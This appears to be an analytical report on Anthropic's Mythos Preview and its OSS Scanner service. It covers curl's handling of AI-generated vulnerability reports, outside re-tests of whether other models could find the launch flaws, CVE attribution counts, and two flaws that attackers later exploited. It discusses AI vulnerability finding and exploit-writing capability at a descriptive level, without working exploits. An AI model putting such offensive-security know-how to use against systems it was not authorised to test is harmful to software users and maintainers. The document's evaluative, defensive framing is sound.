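As part of Glasswing, Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract and waited weeks, but never got access. Someone who already had the model offered to scan curl for him instead. He accepted and received the report on 6 May 2026.

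Stenberg (2026) published the result five days later in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about limitations that curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false alarms among them.

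He had expected a much longer list. He concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools. But he also wrote that AI tools in general find flaws significantly better than traditional code analysers, and that projects without them give attackers time to find the flaws first.

The curl scan was a hard test for Mythos Preview. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were already gone, as Stenberg acknowledged. The scan was also only an initial one, whereas Anthropic had run the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD.

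Curl had more flaws than those on the short list. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities that people had found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. Four were of medium severity and 14 were of low severity, and one of the 18 was 25 years old.

### Why curl changed how it takes in reports

curl is a small project. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) counts about 25 people at its annual meeting in late May, five of them maintainers. In another post that month, Stenberg wrote that security reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024, or more than one a day. For each real flaw, the team has to write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. His wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time, and he thought he might soon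 have to cut them.

This complaint was about reports from everyone, not Anthropic's in particular, and it was not that the reports were bogus. In 2025, fewer than one in twenty submissions to curl described a real vulnerability, and many described ones that AI had made up. Stenberg says such reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and the challenge is now "high volume, high quality". He rejects the advice to ignore AI reports, because that would leave real flaws open to attack.

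On 26 October, curl began requiring researchers to submit flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private until there is a fix. Stenberg attributed the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. He hopes outsiders will help assess the flaws and check the fixes, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor ones. The project had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but if curl refuses a CVE record for a real vulnerability, someone else can issue it through the CVE programme's appeals process.

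### One serious flaw and 45 minor reports

Anthropic's most valuable report to curl came on September 15, when Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free flaw, CVE-2026-92392, in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, which Anthropic had not yet launched publicly. A malicious server could in principle use the flaw to run code on the machine sending the upload, though Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely.

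The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. As of May, curl had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023. In *OSS Scanner*, an article for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) quotes Stenberg calling the new flaw "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years".

A curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner at the end of October, and the next batch of reports arrived on 5 November in an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The scanner had rated one medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to soften the impact on the team.

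VulnCheck's figure of 19 rejected reports out of 34 was an interim count, taken while nine of the 34 still awaited a verdict. In the final count of all 45 reports, the team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not even bugs. The remaining report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

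VulnCheck argued that the interim count called Anthropic's true positive rates into question. The final count casts much less doubt on them, because they measure whether a bug is real, and 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified real problems. But only 11% described what curl considers a vulnerability. Stenberg called the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He added that curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, which would have reduced the number it confirmed.

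He also complained that the reports were too long and that many of the bugs were theoretical problems no user had ever run into. He said a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most fixes took human work. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. He said curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Anthropic's reports were a small part of curl's security work in 2026. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year by November, and at most seven of them are among the Anthropic findings described here.

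### Favourable accounts

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the OpenSSL library, was much more positive in October. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes him calling AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling". He said Anthropic's reports, including the model's unedited output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly valued reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those right away.

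Todd Ouska of wolfSSL was also pleased. In a statement that Anthropic published with the launch of OSS Scanner, he wrote that wolfSSL had received 74 reports, that all but two were valid, and that five became CVE records. His numbers look surprisingly similar to curl's:

| Project | Reports of vulnerabilities | Real problems, according to the project | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
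| curl, May scan | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| wolfSSL, by October | 74 | 72 | 5 given CVE records |
| curl, November batch | 45 | 41 | 5 |

Five of the 72 wolfSSL reports, about 7%, led to a CVE record, a lower share than curl confirmed in November. The projects may apply different standards, and Ouska did not say how severe the flaws were. These shares do not explain why one maintainer was satisfied and the other was considering leaving. A maintainer who welcomes ordinary bug reports would find all 72 useful, while an overloaded one would find only the five useful.

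FFmpeg, which praised Anthropic's patches, and radare2's lone maintainer, who spotted no false alarms in his scanner reports, were also favourable.

### Requests to slow down and requests for everything

Anthropic wrote in its May update that several maintainers had described themselves as severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Others asked Anthropic to send them bugs directly, without further assessment. Anthropic had sent 1,129 such reports by then, and the model had rated 175 of them high or critical in severity.

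Those 1,129 made up about 71% of what Anthropic had reported by then. A few large projects could account for most of them, so the figure does not mean that most maintainers wanted unchecked reports. Anthropic did not say how many projects had made either request, or which ones. Its dashboard now says that it considers the severity of the findings and how many reports a maintainer already has.

### How OSS Scanner works

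On 8 October, Anthropic turned the direct reports into a regular service. OSS Scanner is free and voluntary, and follows the model of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for random testing of open-source software. A project goes through these steps:

1. A core maintainer applies through GitHub with a contact address and a file of instructions for building the software. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant really is a core maintainer.
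2. Anthropic's models search the code without internet access. Other AI agents check the findings, but no person does.
3. The maintainers receive a bundle of reports by email. Each has an explanation and a way to reproduce the fault, and some have a suggested patch.
4. The maintainers decide what is real, how serious it is and what to fix first.
5. Later scans look for new flaws and for any that earlier scans missed.

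Anthropic admits that the scanner can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. To address this, maintainers can tell it which parts of the software to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity.

Unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its normal process, the 90 days may start when it tells the maintainers. Projects can pause the reports or leave at any time. Two days after the launch, Cornelißen found nine projects on the public list, including Bitcoin Core, Botan and the package manager Homebrew.

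To check the quality of the findings, Anthropic had professional testers examine 97 rated high or critical from an early version, in 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough for a normal disclosure, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Cornelißen objected at the time that this sample left out medium and low findings, which he expected to cause much of the drudgery. The November batch for curl supports his objection, since it contained nothing above medium.

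### Removing a bottleneck or moving the work

Anthropic justifies the scanner by saying that its human reviewers were delaying reports of real flaws, which attackers could find independently in the meantime. Maintainers who want reports sooner can now have them. They also know their code better than an outside reviewer does, and as Arapov said, a report with a working exploit takes little time to verify.

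VulnCheck sees the same service as a transfer of work from Anthropic to maintainers. Cornelißen largely agrees, though he stresses that nobody has to join. He makes three further objections:

- The scanner helps the projects that need it least. On its page for the service, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company says it is for projects that can already keep up with verified high and critical reports. A library that two people maintain after work has to wait for Anthropic's reviewers.
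- The project carries the risk. Under the terms of service, maintainers must check every report and patch themselves, and Anthropic's total liability is at most $1,000.
- Without a deadline, a real flaw can sit unread in a mailbox, and the software's users will not learn about it.

The first objection is partly a defence of the service, since sending hundreds of unchecked reports to a struggling project would do more harm than good. Anthropic also does not exclude every small project, as the radare2 case shows. The third objection is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot tell how many serious findings maintainers have received but not yet read.

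The terms, as Cornelißen describes them, also conflict with curl's new policy. They require projects to keep each report secret until the flaw is fixed, but Stenberg posted all 45 publicly before the team had assessed them. He does not mention an objection from Anthropic.

Cornelißen also has a stake in the question because he runs a small AI-based search for flaws that checks each finding before reporting it. His *Glasswing* (2026) says the search has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. The equivalent figure for Anthropic's reports was about 12% in November. He credits the checking for his result, but 15 projects can also absorb 120 findings much more easily than 680 projects can absorb Anthropic's 5,087.

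Whether the scanner saves work overall depends on what it reports. curl's September report was worth far more than the effort of checking it. In November, the curl team had to assess 45 reports to find five minor vulnerabilities, though it also got 36 bugs to fix. A project that could ask for only high and critical findings would keep most of the security benefit and avoid much of the extra work.

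### Money and help for maintainers

Anthropic has promised open-source groups money and access to its models. At launch, it pledged $4 million in donations. In May, it announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process and sort bug reports. It also pointed to Claude for Open Source, a programme that supports maintainers and contributors. In August, according to The Next Web (2026), it committed a further $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

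Credits pay for the use of Anthropic's models but not for salaries. They can still reduce the workload if a model drafts patches or sorts duplicate reports, but a person has to check the results. Neither Anthropic nor Alpha-Omega is known to have published figures showing that the support has shortened a project's backlog.

curl's experience gives only a little evidence of the effect. Stenberg thanked Anthropic and Alpha-Omega for the scan in May, which found real bugs, but the scan also gave his team more reports to check. What he asked for later that month was paid developers. He wanted companies that use curl in their products to buy support contracts, so that the project could spread the work among more people. He did not expect that to happen, and wrote that curl would probably have to "ride out this storm by ourselves".

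## Outside tests of the findings

Maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real, but not that finding it required Mythos Preview, and outside experts disagree about that. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true". A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, concludes that Mythos is probably much better than current models at finding and exploiting flaws. The essay adds that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, a security company whose tests feature heavily in the sceptics' case.

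### Epoch AI's review of the public evidence

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two models had looked closer in earlier comparisons, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several benchmarks had become too easy to show a difference between the models.

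The index includes academic benchmarks such as Cybench and simulated attacks run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on the simulated attacks. The benchmarks and simulated attacks measure general ability, not whether another model could have found the flaws Anthropic disclosed. Some of the scores come from AI companies, and one of the benchmarks that most raised Mythos Preview's score was Anthropic's own.

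Epoch AI counted CVE records because models already scored close to the maximum on the available benchmarks for finding flaws. High- and critical-severity records from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Both that rise and a surge in spending coincided with the launch. Anthropic was giving its partners credits to use the model, and OpenAI had its own programme. A company that searches ten times as much code will find more flaws even if its model is no better. Epoch AI therefore could not tell how much more Mythos Preview would find on a fixed budget. It thought the main practical benefits were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

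The curl scan in May produced one minor vulnerability, but people found 18 more in curl afterward, so neither the scan nor earlier AI tools had found them all. Epoch AI therefore went too far when it also argued from the scan that the earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there.

### Small models shown the faulty function

AISLE published its first test within two days of the launch. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who founded AISLE, describes giving eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw. Several were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fort told the models that the function handled network data whose length the sender controlled. All eight found the missing length check.

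The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, described the OpenBSD code as "robust". All the models had a hint in the prompt to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap round, which is one of the hardest parts of the flaw to notice.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test three times with each of six models. They found the flaw in the old code every time, but wrongly reported one in the corrected code in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

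This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would also score perfectly on faulty code. But the models were not simply guessing, since they identified the specific mistake and mostly calculated the remaining buffer space correctly.

### Why searching a whole system is harder

Suppose an operating system has 10,000 functions, and one of them has a serious flaw. Suppose also that a model always recognises that flaw but wrongly flags one safe function in 20. If a tester shows it only the faulty function, it scores 100%. If it searches the whole system, it produces one correct report and about 500 false ones, and somebody has to work out which one is correct.

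The tester also gives away information by choosing the function. A searcher has to decide which code deserves attention, and work out what an attacker controls and whether a check elsewhere makes the code safe.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, compared how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in the whole file and in the faulty function alone. Each model looked for each flaw eight times each way. None found either flaw reliably in the whole file. When given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the problem every time. The models gave only a few complete answers on the OpenBSD flaw, even when given the function alone.

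Vidoc, another security company, got much better results from two of the same models by organising the search differently. Its paper *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* explains that each model first divided the file into sections. Separate copies of the model then examined one section each, and could look at other files to check suspected flaws. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts.

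| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw found | OpenBSD flaw fully found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | Faulty function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | Whole file | 2 of 40 runs as the main finding | 0 of 40 runs |
| Vidoc | Whole file, divided by the model | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs, all by Opus 4.6 |
| AISLE, second test | Whole file | 13 of 18 runs | No result published |

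Vidoc also tested both models on the FFmpeg flaw, three times each. Both raised concerns about the right general area, but neither found the mistake. Vidoc gives no count of false alarms for any of its tests.

Niels Provos, the programmer who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, also tested models on the flaw. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes how Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the old code but could not run OpenBSD to confirm it. He then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it reproduced the crash on a real OpenBSD system. His result shows that these models could analyze and confirm the flaw, but he already knew what it was.

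None of these testers ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so nobody knows how it would have scored. Anthropic succeeded on OpenBSD using about a thousand runs spread over many files, while these testers gave each model only three or eight attempts. A model that failed in these tests might succeed with more attempts.

### AISLE's reply to its critics

Fort accepted that his first results were an upper limit on what the models could do alone. But he argued that any well-designed system narrows the search before asking a model to analyse the code. Anthropic's system did this by starting with the most promising files.

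In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested a scanner that reads every file without being told where to look. One step writes a short security briefing on each file, another searches the file, and a third tries to reject false alarms. The prompts include general advice about common memory errors in C and C++.

The scanner ran on the FreeBSD file three times with each of six models. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the corrected version, a large improvement on the first test. The second figure counts only false reports of this flaw, so the scanner may have raised other false alarms about the file.

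AISLE next ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, roughly 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of candidates passed the automatic checks. The company examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked and reported several bugs to FreeBSD, whose maintainers had confirmed at least one by the time Fort wrote. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost under $100 in model fees.

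The full scan is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in an operating system. It is weaker evidence about the launch flaw, because Fort does not say whether the scanner would have ranked that flaw among the few dozen candidates that AISLE examined. He also reports no result for the harder OpenBSD flaw.

clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, repeated the experiment with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Neither model's final list included the flaw the first time. One model, Gemma 4 31B, had produced 30 findings that passed every check, and clearbluejar read them all and found only one real defect, a different one.

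The failed steps mostly succeeded when repeated. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the right file, and the other model kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the checking step. False alarms remained the bigger problem. An extra step to test whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5, and kept the real flaw when clearbluejar added it to the list.

Most of these testers sell related products or services. AISLE and Vidoc sell systems built around AI models, so they benefit if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, and clearbluejar teaches a course on this kind of work. Their results are still fairly compatible, because the hit rate depended heavily on how each tester organised the search.

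### When other people found the same flaws

Independent discovery avoids some of these problems, because the second finder does not know there is anything to find. OpenSSL's security notice of 7 April, the day of the launch, contains a clear case. Two AISLE researchers reported a low-severity flaw in OpenSSL's encryption code on 6 January and wrote the fix, and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic independently reported the same flaw on 10 March (OpenSSL, 2026).

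AISLE was therefore 63 days ahead. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort presents this lead as support for his view that the system matters more than the model. He also cautions against sweeping conclusions from one case. The gap is little evidence of speed, because Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview on 24 February, only two weeks before Gaynor's report. OpenSSL does not say which model Gaynor used, though Fort thinks it was probably Mythos.

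Others were also finding the same flaws. Between 13 February and 30 March, OpenSSL received six separate reports of another flaw in that notice from individuals and from researchers at universities and companies, with AISLE's arriving last. Anthropic is credited on only one of the notice's seven flaws, and AISLE on five.

Projects had patched 18 of the ledger's findings before Anthropic reported them, and these may include more such cases. If all 18 were among the 202 fixed entries in September, they made up about one in eleven of those entries. Garrity expects the problem to grow while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue.

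But these 18 cases do not show that someone else found each flaw first. Claude may have found some of them before the patch, and Anthropic may have reported them only afterwards. A maintainer may also have removed a flaw while rewriting the code for another reason. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out any flaw that Anthropic never reported because it noticed an existing fix.

### Did finding the flaws require Mythos Preview?

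Finding the FreeBSD flaw almost certainly did not require Mythos Preview, since several weaker models found it when given the whole file without being told which function to examine. Given Vidoc's results, Opus 4.6 could probably have found the OpenBSD flaw in a well-organised search, although Vidoc chose the file. No outside test has shown another model finding the FFmpeg flaw.

Mythos Preview may still be considerably better at searching. It caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels of Anthropic's crash benchmark, while Carlini and colleagues reported only around 250 to 275 each for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That comparison keeps the number of attempts equal but not the cost, so it does not answer Epoch AI's question about a fixed budget.

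Outside tests of other kinds of code give mixed results. The security company XBOW, which had access to Mythos Preview, called it "substantially better than prior models" at finding possible vulnerabilities, as quoted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. But Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th out of 17 by the share of known flaws it found in one category of web vulnerability. Semgrep warned that it had scored Mythos by a different method and that the product it tested was set up to look for many kinds of flaw.

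The re-tests also cover only a few published flaws, and the testers already knew what those flaws were. The re-tests therefore cannot show how many of Anthropic's thousands of other findings an earlier model would have made.

### Did exploiting them require it?

The evidence for a real advance is much stronger here. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Epoch AI explains that a model at that level can run any code inside the browser's sandbox, so it has not taken over the whole computer.

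The re-tests provide little evidence against this. Vidoc did not attempt the FreeBSD exploit. AISLE asked its models how they would exploit the flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but nobody built or ran the proposed exploits. Fort accepts that writing exploits may depend more on having a leading model, though he considers exploit writing less important for defenders. Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes exploit writing, rather than detection, as the model's biggest advance.

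Calif's success with Opus 4.6 is the best evidence that the FreeBSD exploit did not strictly require Mythos Preview. However, no outsider is known to have tested whether Opus 4.6 could have written the exploit without help.

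## Published CVE records and known attacks

Outsiders can use public CVE records to check part of Anthropic's work without relying on the company's totals. Each record lists the affected product, and many also credit the people who found the flaw. Since April, VulnCheck has tracked the records that credit Anthropic and compared them with its list of flaws that attackers have used.

### The 40 records in April

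On 15 April, eight days after the launch, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records containing the word "Anthropic". It set aside 35 because they concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in third-party integrations. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them:

| Software | Records | Finders named in the credits |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 28 | Seven Anthropic researchers |
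| wolfSSL | 9 | Calif with Anthropic (8), Carlini (1) |
| NGINX Plus, a web server | 1 | Calif with Anthropic |
| FreeBSD | 1 | Carlini |
| OpenSSL | 1 | Two AISLE researchers and Gaynor of Anthropic |

VulnCheck's summary credits Calif with ten records, but its list shows only nine, because the wolfSSL flaw that let attackers forge certificates is credited to Carlini alone.

The only record VulnCheck could explicitly tie to Glasswing was the FreeBSD one, which the launch post names. None of the 40 credits identifies the model more specifically than "Claude", so it was impossible to tell from the records alone how many of the other 39 flaws Mythos Preview had found. All 28 Firefox records probably came from the earlier search with Opus 4.6, which leaves at most about a dozen flaws that Mythos Preview could have found.

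VulnCheck was also wrong to write that the launch examples (the OpenBSD flaw, the FFmpeg flaw and the Linux chains) were all "still under embargo pending patches". OpenBSD and FFmpeg had both published their fixes in March, and the statement was only partly right about Linux. The error may have arisen because neither the OpenBSD nor the FFmpeg flaw is among the 40 records, so a search of CVE records would not have found their fixes.

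### How the count reached 442

VulnCheck later widened its search to include GitHub advisories, the notes attached to Linux kernel changes, and Anthropic's ledger. Garrity also reads advisories by hand to catch flaws that the searches miss. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVE records attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 up to then.

The wider search was needed to catch records such as the one for the flaw in the publishing system Ghost. That record dates from 20 February, but VulnCheck's April list omits it, presumably because the record did not mention Anthropic. VulnCheck says credits are inconsistent because each organisation that issues CVE records fills in the credit field in its own way.

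VulnCheck divides 442 records by the seven months since the launch to get an average of 63 a month. That is too high, because the Ghost record and others predate the launch. Dividing by the nearly nine months since 20 February gives an average of about 51.

VulnCheck counts 442 CVE records, nearly twice the 230 that Anthropic counts on its dashboard, partly because the two counts cover different work. For example, none of the 28 CVE records for Firefox are listed by name on the dashboard.

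The 442 CVE records are a poor measure of what Mythos Preview has found. They include flaws that older models found and the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE reported first. They also undercount its findings, because Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities share only three records and the OpenBSD fix has none.

The 0.5% share is also a weak measure of importance, because a flaw in an obscure program counts as much in the catalogue as one in Linux.

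### The rise in severe flaws in 2026

The number of severe flaws made public has risen far more than the 442 records can explain. Epoch AI counts high- and critical-severity CVE records from only 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla, because some other sources are less reliable. Its June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the launch.

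Most of the flaws Anthropic has named are in software this count does not cover. Only eight of the 95 CVE records named on its dashboard are for products from the 21 organisations. Three are in Cisco's virus scanner ClamAV, two in Linux, and one each in OpenSSL, Mozilla's NSS library and Amazon's Firecracker. Microsoft alone fixed 622 flaws in July, more than VulnCheck has attributed to Anthropic all year.

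Mythos Preview may still have contributed to the rise, because several of the 21 organisations are Glasswing partners and could have used it on their own code without saying so. Epoch AI thinks the increase is "almost certainly" due in part to flaws becoming easier to find, but may also be due in part to more people looking for them.

Epoch AI's figures also depend on severity scores, which can differ widely from the developer's own rating. The OpenSSL flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both reported has a score of 9.1 (critical) in VulnCheck's April list, but OpenSSL rated it low.

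### The two flaws that attackers have used

By 9 November, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on two of the 442 flaws:

| | Ghost | Rejetto HFS |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-26980 | CVE-2026-61500 |
| Found by | Anthropic | Horizon3, a security company |
| CVE record published | 20 February | 13 July |
| First fixed version | 6.19.1 | 3.2.1 |
| Attacks seen | By 26 May | From 1 October |

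The Ghost flaw let anyone read a website's database without logging in. It affected versions 3.24.0 to 6.19.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), and has a critical severity score of 9.4. Researchers at the Chinese security company Qianxin identified more than 700 affected domains, including those of universities and online media, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026), a warning from Thailand's national computer emergency team. The warning appeared 95 days after the CVE record.

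Mythos Preview cannot have found the SQL injection flaw in Ghost's Content API. MITRE's *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026) shows that the flaw's CVE number was reserved on 17 February, a week before Anthropic's staff got the model. An earlier Claude model probably found it.

The other flaw was in Rejetto HFS, a small program for sharing files over the web. The program created a secret key with a random number generator not designed for security, which could let an attacker take over the server without a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026) rates the flaw critical, with a score of 9.8 under version 3 of the scoring system and 9.3 under version 4. eSecurity Planet's *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 Under Active Exploitation* (2026) advises users to install version 3.2.1 or later. The fix came out in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Two Days to Fix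 the HFS Bug Behind GT13* (2026).

Horizon3 found the HFS flaw with Mythos through Project Glasswing. It announced the release of the details on 30 September, in a post reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026). VulnCheck saw the first attacks a day later, according to 三村's *Horizon3、Claude Mythosを使いRejetto HFSの重大な脆弱性 CVE-2026-61500を発見* (2026), a report for a Japanese security news site.

The timing suggests that the published details helped the attackers, although they could also have worked from the July patch. Horizon3 had waited 79 days after the CVE record appeared to publish them, much longer than the 45 days Anthropic usually allows after a patch, but people who had not updated were still vulnerable.

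The October activity that VulnCheck detected was small-scale probing, according to ThreatRoundup. A more serious case emerged in late November. GreyNoise's *An Active Intrusion Campaign Against Check Point Security Management Servers* describes attacks on at least 22 organisations between 17 October and 2 November. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (2026), the attackers had taken over an HFS server and used it to support them. The 22 organisations were victims of attacks on Check Point's products, not of the HFS flaw.

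CISA added the HFS flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 30 November and gave US federal civilian agencies until 3 December to deal with it. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) calls that deadline unusually short. Another flaw added the same day had a deadline of 14 December. A notice on Horizon3's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* page calls the HFS flaw the first publicly known Glasswing discovery in the catalogue.

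CISA's entry came two months after VulnCheck first saw attacks, so attackers may be using a flaw that is not in the catalogue. This could be true of the FreeBSD flaw, which is not in the catalogue but has had public exploit code since 31 March. It is also not one of the two flaws that VulnCheck identified as exploited, neither of which appeared in the launch post.

### Why there have been so few known attacks

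VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. If attackers have used only 0.45% of the flaws, perhaps most of the flaws are of little use to them. But the number could also be low because Glasswing worked as intended and developers fixed the flaws before attackers knew about them.

Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck found two exploited flaws among 442 CVE records, which is close to the usual rate. SecPod's *What Attackers Actually Exploited* counts 75 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws from April to June 2026. At that pace, CISA would have added about 260 between January and 9 November, or roughly 0.3% of the CVE records published in that time. The same share of 442 records would be one or two.

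This comparison is rough because VulnCheck and CISA keep separate lists, and some of the flaws CISA added were first published as long ago as 2008. Two cases are also very few to base a rate on. The true rate for flaws like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%, which ranges from well below the usual rate to several times above it. There is therefore no good evidence that attackers find the flaws Anthropic reported more or less useful than average.

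Even a precise figure for the usual rate would not show which explanation is right, because many other flaws in the catalogue also had a fix before they became public. A better comparison would be with flaws of similar severity in similar software that other researchers had also reported privately. If attackers used the flaws Anthropic found much less often over the same period, early patching could not explain the difference, because both groups had early patches. To measure how much patching helped, researchers would also need to know how many users had installed each fix and whether attackers were trying the flaws on machines without it. No such study of Anthropic's findings is known.

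The kinds of flaws involved give some support to VulnCheck's view. About seven in ten of the CVE records named on Anthropic's dashboard are for memory errors, which can take a lot of work to exploit reliably. SecPod identifies login failures, unsafe file handling and injected commands as the weaknesses that repeatedly led to full control of a system in the cases CISA added. The two exploited flaws are closer to SecPod's description than to Anthropic's typical finding, because neither is a memory error or required a login. Attackers also favour certain vendors' products. Microsoft and Cisco products accounted for 22 of CISA's 75 additions, while Anthropic's named findings are almost all in open-source projects.

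No known attack on either flaw came before its fix, so attackers seem to have used both as N-days rather than zero-days. This timing partly supports the case for early patching. The fixes protected people who installed them promptly, but hundreds of Ghost sites were still vulnerable in the spring.

It is also too early to judge many of the flaws. Some of the 442 records were only weeks old in November, and attackers sometimes exploit a flaw years after its publication. The count covers only public flaws. If someone attacked one of the thousands that Anthropic has reported but not yet named, outsiders could not connect the attack to Anthropic's report.
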